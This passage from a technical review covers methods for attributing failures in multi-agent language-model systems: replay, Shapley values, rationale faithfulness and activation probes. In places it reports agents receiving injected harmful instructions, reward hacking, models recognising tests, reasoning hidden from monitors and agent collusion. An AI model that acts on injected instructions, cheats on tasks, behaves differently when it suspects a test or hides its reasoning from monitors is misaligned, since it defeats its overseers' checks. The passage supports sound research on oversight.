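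| Redrawn from | Runs that end in a wrong refund | Change from the recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 60% | −40 points |
| Step 2 | 60% | −40 points |
| Step 3 | 100% | 0 |
| Step 4 | 100% | 0 |

A run restarted at step 1, where the agent looks up the order, also redraws the decision at step 2, so the lookup misleadingly seems to matter as much as the decision. Shah therefore selects the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero, here step 2, because it is the last point where choosing again can still rescue the run.

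The rule's result depends on the number of re-runs. If redrawing the last step makes 2% of failed runs succeed by luck, 20 re-runs will usually miss this, but a thousand would detect it, and the rule would then blame the last step instead. An analyst should therefore set a minimum effect in advance. Redrawing also misses consistent mistakes. If an agent misreads a policy every time, the test will show no effect, even though correcting the mistake might make every run succeed.

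The third drawback is that the latest effective step may not be where the error began. In the earlier example of a verifier that approves an invented date, Shah's rule can select the approval if the verifier would sometimes catch the mistake on another try, while *SearchAuditor* (2026) selects the step that set the run on the wrong path. Replay can show that the run could be rescued at either step, but not which step should be called the cause.

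### When two steps fail together

Testing one step at a time can count the same failure twice. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent chooses again. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so the failure rate falls from 100% to 9%, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the second lowers it from 100% to 30%, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, although redrawing both steps lowers the failure rate by only 0.91.

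Shah uses Shapley values to divide this total. The players are the steps, and v(S) is the failure rate when the steps in S keep their recorded actions and the agent redraws the others. It is 0.09 if neither step keeps its action, 0.30 if one does, and 1 if both do. Each step's Shapley value is therefore

$$\frac{(0.30-0.09)+(1-0.30)}{2}=0.455$$

In a synthetic test with the same total, Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for an irrelevant third step. The estimates added up to 0.909, compared with an exact total of 0.91.

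The program samples random orders of the steps and makes fresh runs for every group. Reusing old results would require fewer runs but make the estimates look more certain than they are. For a run of 40 steps, sampling 100 orders with ten runs per group takes 41,000 runs. Some combinations may make no sense, such as a run that keeps the recorded refund even though the agent has now decided against one.

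Shah tested the program on two invented cases with known causes. In one, only the middle of three steps mattered, and the rule found that step. These tests show that the calculations work, but not that the method finds the right step in a long agent run with real tools.

### A proposed reporting standard

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argued in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (November 2026) that reading a finished log cannot show whether something caused a failure or merely occurred alongside it. Anyone who says that an agent failed because of something in its history should therefore change that part of the history and run the agent again.

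They name four kinds of change:

- repair the errors in the history;
- keep the same words but attribute them to a different source;
- replace the history with harmless text of the same length;
- insert an error that was not there.

The second kind can have a large effect. In earlier research that they cite, models explicitly corrected a false claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory rather than from their own reasoning.

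Pakhomov and Nijkamp report two experiments as warnings. The first used ActBench, a safety benchmark in which harmful instructions reach agents through service replies, files and other routes. Service replies carried the instructions in 84.9% of the runs with unsafe actions, but 84.6% of the labelled tasks used service replies, so the high share is not evidence that they are especially dangerous. After adjustment for the type of behaviour and attack, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data are consistent with service replies being either more or less dangerous than the other routes.

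The second experiment tested whether a restored run continues like the original. The researchers saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed program, rather than a language model, then took the remaining actions. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

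The saved states lacked the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. An analyst should therefore compare restored runs with the original run, not only with one another. The program retried until it succeeded, so every run ended with the same result. The experiment doesn't show how often such differences would change what a real agent does.

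The proposed standard has two requirements.

- A causal claim needs re-runs in which the suspected part of the history is absent, different or attributed to another source. Alternatively, it can rely on a method that researchers have validated against such re-runs, with its error rates and uncertainty.
- The report must state how closely restored runs match the original when nobody edits the history. It can show that they are identical, or that their outcomes differ by less than a margin set in advance. It must also show that the check can detect a difference.

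Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no earlier method, including DoVer and Causal Agent Replay, that reports the measurement in the second requirement. They have not yet applied the standard.

The first requirement is reasonable for any causal explanation. How much the second matters depends on the explanation's purpose. Comparing corrected and unchanged runs is valid if both start from the same restored copy, even if that copy differs from the original run. This may be enough for a developer choosing a repair, but someone explaining a particular past failure also needs evidence that the copy represents that failure.

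### Random models and a changing world

Restoring a state is more reliable than restarting the whole task. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of the 54 failed at least once. Full restarts reproduced a recorded failure in 68% of attempts, compared with 81% when the researchers restored the earlier steps by replaying the recorded replies of models and tools. Their program stops if an agent makes a request that does not match the record.

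After the restored part, the models and tools run live again, so their responses can differ from those in the original run. In one case, Wikipedia's service answered the original request but rejected the repeated one because it had received too many requests. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a hosted model, and none of the four comparable replies matched. A model on their own system reproduced all 34 calls. The hosted sample is tiny, but the mismatches are a reason to repeat runs even when the settings look identical.

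Tools with side effects are a bigger problem, since re-running an agent 40 times could send 40 emails or issue 40 refunds. The analyst needs simulated versions of such tools, and Shah's method does not cover real ones. Replaying recorded results is not enough, because a corrected agent may make a request that the original never made. The restored message history must also match the restored state of the systems the agent acts on. If the analyst deletes a wrong refund from the messages but leaves it in the database, the agent faces a situation that would not have arisen without the mistake.

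The number of runs required limits how many steps an analyst can test. The flight example takes 40 runs for one step, so testing all 60 steps of a longer run would take 2,400. It is more practical to pick two or three candidate steps by reading the log and replay only those. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) reduces the computation further by resampling a single decision with edited information, but this shows only whether the decision changes, not whether the task succeeds. The system also needs checkpoints, which took about a thousand lines of code and a few days to add to one agent framework for DoVer.

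### Corrections that contain the answer

Sometimes a correction succeeds only because it gives the agents the answer, as when it replaces a wrong final answer with the right one. In DoVer and AgenTracer, the model that writes the correction sees the true answer. Its instructions forbid revealing the answer, but the search term or website it chooses can still give the agents a hint.

Canale and Soulis limit the correction to one tool action and remove or shorten its free text, so it cannot contain a plan. But a refund of exactly the right amount still supplies part of the solution. To check for this, the analyst can give the agents the same information at a later step. If they succeed just as often, the test shows that they lacked the information, but not that they should have obtained it at the suspected step.

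A correct final answer is also weak evidence that the agents avoided the original mistake. Luan and colleagues describe a task about how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve. The agents could not get the weather records. In one re-run, they still had no records but gave the accepted answer, 30%, from general knowledge. When a re-run produces the right answer, the analyst should therefore also check that the suspected mistake is gone.

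## Using the models' stated reasons and internal states

Re-running a step can show that a component's output mattered, but not why the component produced it. To find out why, an analyst can look for evidence in the reasons that language models write down and in measurements of their internal states. Both describe one component at a time, so the analyst still has to connect them to the combined decision.

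### When a final model writes the explanation

In many systems, a final model reads the other models' answers and writes a decision with a rationale. This rationale is only the output of one component, so it doesn't necessarily explain how the whole system reached the decision.

The rationale may justify a choice that the aggregation rule made. *MediHive* (2026) describes a team of medical agents with a final model, called the Reporter, that confirms an answer if enough agents agree on it. Otherwise, the Reporter adds up the confidence scores of the agents behind each answer. It also assembles a reasoning trace from the agents' stored outputs. Suppose three agents choose diagnosis A with a confidence of 0.5 each, two choose B with 0.8 each, and three out of five is too few for agreement. B wins by 1.6 to 1.5. A trace made up of the medical arguments for B would not show that B won only because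 its two supporters reported more confidence.

The rationale may also leave out dissent. In *MAVEN* (2026), the instructions allow the summarising model either to state a contradiction between drafts or to choose the side with stronger evidence. If it chooses a side, readers may never learn that another draft disagreed. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) found that a wrong consensus had suppressed a correct minority view in 728 of 15,601 audits (4.7%, ranging from 2.6% to 6.4% across the six datasets). Most cases probably had no correct minority to suppress, so the rate among those that did would be higher. The researchers left one system out of this test because it counts votes and writes no account of its decision, although the vote count in such a system does record the dissent.

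Finally, the rationale may give a reason that none of the component models used. In the earlier insurance case, a majority accepts each condition, but a majority also rejects the claim because two of the three models each find a different condition unmet. A summary stating that the damage was "neither covered nor within the policy period" would combine their reasons into a judgment that none of the models made.

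An analyst can find many of these faults by reading. For each reason in the rationale, the analyst looks for a component output that contains it, then lists the verdicts the rationale omits and writes down the rule used to choose the answer. Reading cannot show whether the final model relied on the reasons it gave. In an example from *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026), one agent failed to get a video's transcript and another found the relevant quotation by searching the web. The final model wrote that the search and prior knowledge both supported the answer, and the paper concludes that the model gave the failed attempt less weight. That conclusion rests on the model's account. An analyst could test that account by removing the search result and running the final model again, and the answer might well stay the same, since the model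 could apparently produce the quotation without it.

Models are often wrong about which inputs they need. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested ten models that read both text and pictures. In one task, the models named a film's genres from its plot summary and poster, and stated which answer they would have given from each input alone. The researchers then gave them each input alone.

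| Which input alone gives the same genres? | According to the models | When tested |
|---|---|---|
| Only the plot summary | 48.8% | 25.5% |
| Neither | 14.3% | 38% |

In 78 of 80 settings, the models also underestimated how much a missing input would change their answers. In the other two, supplying the input did not change their answers. When the researchers removed a hint that repeating the current answer was normal, two of the models predicted changes for a median of 32.0% of films instead of 10.3%. Across several wordings and tasks, they still usually predicted too few changes. The researchers tested single models, but the same test would work on a model that summarises two agents' reports, with the reports replacing the text and the picture.

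### Reasons written during a debate

A stated reason is faithful if it matches what produced the answer. According to *The Reasoning Trap* (2026), earlier measures do not track faithfulness across the rounds of a debate. Newer experiments come closer to doing this by changing what an agent reads or interrupting it before it writes.

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a small model debate multiple-choice questions. When an agent changed its answer, they went back to the point where it had read the others' messages but not yet written anything, and forced it to answer there. For comparison, they did the same with agents that had reconsidered alone.

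| Changed answers already settled before the agent wrote any reasons | After reading other agents | After reconsidering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In roughly half to two-thirds of the answer changes that followed a debate message, the new answer was settled before the agent wrote its reasons. The reasons may still be true, since the agent may be restating an argument from another agent's message that did change its answer. To separate the effect of the other agents' answers from that of their reasoning, Batra and colleagues showed the Qwen model only one or the other. They measured the probability of the other agent's answer relative to that of the model's own previous answer. The answers alone typically multiplied this ratio by 1.8, and the reasoning alone by 3.7.

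Some causes of a model's answer are unlikely to appear in any rationale it gives. When the researchers labelled another agent's text as the model's own earlier opinion, the same ratio shifted towards that text by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. Moving the text elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect. An agent that changed its answer because of the label would presumably still write about the question without mentioning the label.

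Other changes have little to do with the debate. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) took questions on which five agents disagreed and gave each agent three separate second attempts: alone, after seeing only the others' answers, and after seeing their reasoning too. In 1,923 of 5,200 cases (37%), the agent changed its answer when alone. In another 960 (18%), it kept its answer when alone but adopted another agent's after seeing only the answers. An agent's statement that another agent's argument convinced it is weak evidence of persuasion in the 37% of cases, because the agent may well have changed its answer anyway.

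Agents can also express more agreement without changing their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), instructions about tone changed how much agreement the agents expressed, but the agents switched options in only 4.1% to 5.2% of turns. The 37% above is much higher partly because that experiment used only questions on which the agents disagreed.

The reverse problem is that rationales can stop contradicting one another even though the agents have not agreed on any reasons. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) describes agents that delete the disputed steps from their reasoning without replacing them with steps they agree on. Some adopt another agent's answer without its argument, and in the extreme case they give no reasoning at all. In the paper's own format, every agent states whether it agrees with each of the others' claims, and why. This gives an analyst a record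 of which claims remain in dispute, but it also forces the agents to use one another's vocabulary, so their rationales become more similar partly because of the format.

Three matching rationales after a long debate are therefore little more evidence than one. Batra and colleagues applied the formula for the effective number of votes to questions on which the agents initially disagreed. After twelve rounds, three debating agents were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that had reconsidered alone. All these experiments used multiple-choice questions or similar tasks, and Batra and colleagues tested only small models, so the percentages may differ for large models doing longer tasks.

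### Measurements inside one model

A language model turns each piece of text into lists of numbers, called activations, which its layers transform step by step to produce the next word. Researchers use activations in three main ways to explain what a model did.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies cheating on a task, and probes that detect it. In a team of agents, such a probe could help find the ones that cheat, but it would not show whether they cheated because they had seen a teammate's cheat accepted.

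A probe can also detect information that the model hardly uses. Batra and colleagues told the Qwen model that a message came either from a professor or from a member of the public. Given one case of each kind, a simple probe correctly told which was which 85% of the time. Yet changing "member of the public" to "professor" raised the relative probability of the sender's answer by only about 8%, while changing the sender's track record from poor to strong raised it by about 75%.

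Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) explains that the researcher replaces selected activations during a run and measures how much the prediction changes. Batra and colleagues ran each model on two prompts that differed only in whether the sender's track record was described as "strong" or "poor". They copied the activations for that description from the "strong" run into the "poor" run. At layer 12 of 32, this reproduced 24% of the difference between the runs in the Qwen model and 3% in the Llama model, which suggests that the Llama model had moved nearly all of the information to other parts of the text by then.

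A patching result depends on the prompts, the part of the model replaced and the measure of change. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites advice to treat it as evidence of a causal contribution in one set-up, not as a complete account of how the model works. Researchers can also miss a route that information takes through the model. Attention is the mechanism by which a model uses earlier text. When Batra and colleagues blocked attention to the other agents' messages, the messages lost their whole effect in two models but only 80% of it in the Qwen model, which also carries information forward in another kind of layer.

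The third method translates activations into text. *LatentQA* trains a model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. A verbalizer (AV) turns an activation h into a description z, and a reconstructor (AR) tries to recover h from z alone. Training minimises the average error

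$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2,\qquad z\sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot\mid h)$$

A description that captures more of what the activation encodes should allow a better reconstruction. The trained pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The researchers checked some of the descriptions by changing them. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, turned both versions of the description back into activations, and added the difference to the model's state. With a strong enough change, the second line no longer ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked about half the time.

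The descriptions can still contain false details, because training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truth. For a text about a dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring words. An analyst should therefore treat a single striking sentence as a hypothesis to test.

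### Following a cause from one model to another

When models exchange only text, the sender's activations can affect the receiver only through the words of the message. Let h be the sender's original internal state, h′ the state after patching, m the message and y the system's decision. If there is no other channel, the effect of the patch on the probability of y is

$$\Delta=\sum_m\bigl[P(m\mid h')-P(m\mid h)\bigr]\,P(y\mid m)$$

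Suppose one model writes a note on a loan applicant and a second model decides whether to grant the loan. The note contains a warning in 80% of runs, but in only 30% after an analyst patches the first model. The second model refuses the loan in 90% of runs with a warning and 20% without one. The patch therefore lowers the refusal rate from 76% to 41%. This 35-point drop is the 50-point drop in how often the note contains a warning, multiplied by the 70-point difference a warning makes to the refusal rate. If the second model refused equally often with and without a warning, the patch would have no effect on the decision, however much it changed the note.

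To experiment across two models, the analyst therefore has to patch the sender's state, let the sender write a new message, pass that message to the receiver, and run the receiver to the end. The analyst has to repeat this many times, with and without the patch. As a control, the analyst can patch the sender but deliver its original message. Any change in the decision would then point to another channel between the models, such as a shared file.

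Batra and colleagues carried out only the receiver's half of such an experiment, altering the messages and the receiving agent's activations without patching the sender and tracing the effect. They also cite studies that use probes on several agents to detect collusion, compromised agents and coalitions. Those probes can identify agents that share a hidden property, but showing that one agent's internal state caused another's decision requires an intervention.

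Some models communicate without text. In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025), one model passes activations directly to another. This improved results by up to 27.0% over communication in ordinary language and used less than a quarter of the computation. However, there is no message to read, so an analyst has to examine the activations to learn what the sender passed on. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) applies causal tests to a similar arrangement, in which models pass on their stored intermediate results.

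### When to look inside a component

Internal measurements are irrelevant when the rule or the components' outputs contain the answer. If a system refuses a loan by three votes to two, the voting rule fully explains how those votes produced the refusal. If a router sent a question to a weak model because of its cost setting, that model's activations cannot reveal the setting.

Internal measurements are more useful once a replacement or a re-run has identified which component mattered. Suppose a payment agent approved a fraudulent transfer even though a monitor had warned it. Its log may not show whether it overlooked the warning or considered and dismissed it. A clearer message might fix the first problem, while the second calls for different instructions or a different model. A probe can test whether the agent's activations represent the warning, and patching can test whether those activations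 affected the approval.

Activations can also help an analyst judge a re-run, because an agent may behave differently in a simulated environment if it recognises a test. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where the model's activations suggested it believed it was being tested, although it had not written this. Such signs were more common in test transcripts than in real use. If they appear in the re-runs but not in the original run, the re-runs are weaker evidence about the original failure.

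Written reasoning may become a less complete record as models improve. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, reported in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any working. These problems would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for those that the models tested before it could solve this way.

Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

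Examining the internal states of every model in a system is often impractical. Each verbalizer and reconstructor is trained for one model, so a system built from models by three developers would need three pairs. A company that uses those models through a hosted service usually cannot read their activations. The company can still remove a report from the summarising model's input, run that model again and compare the new output with the reasons the model gave.
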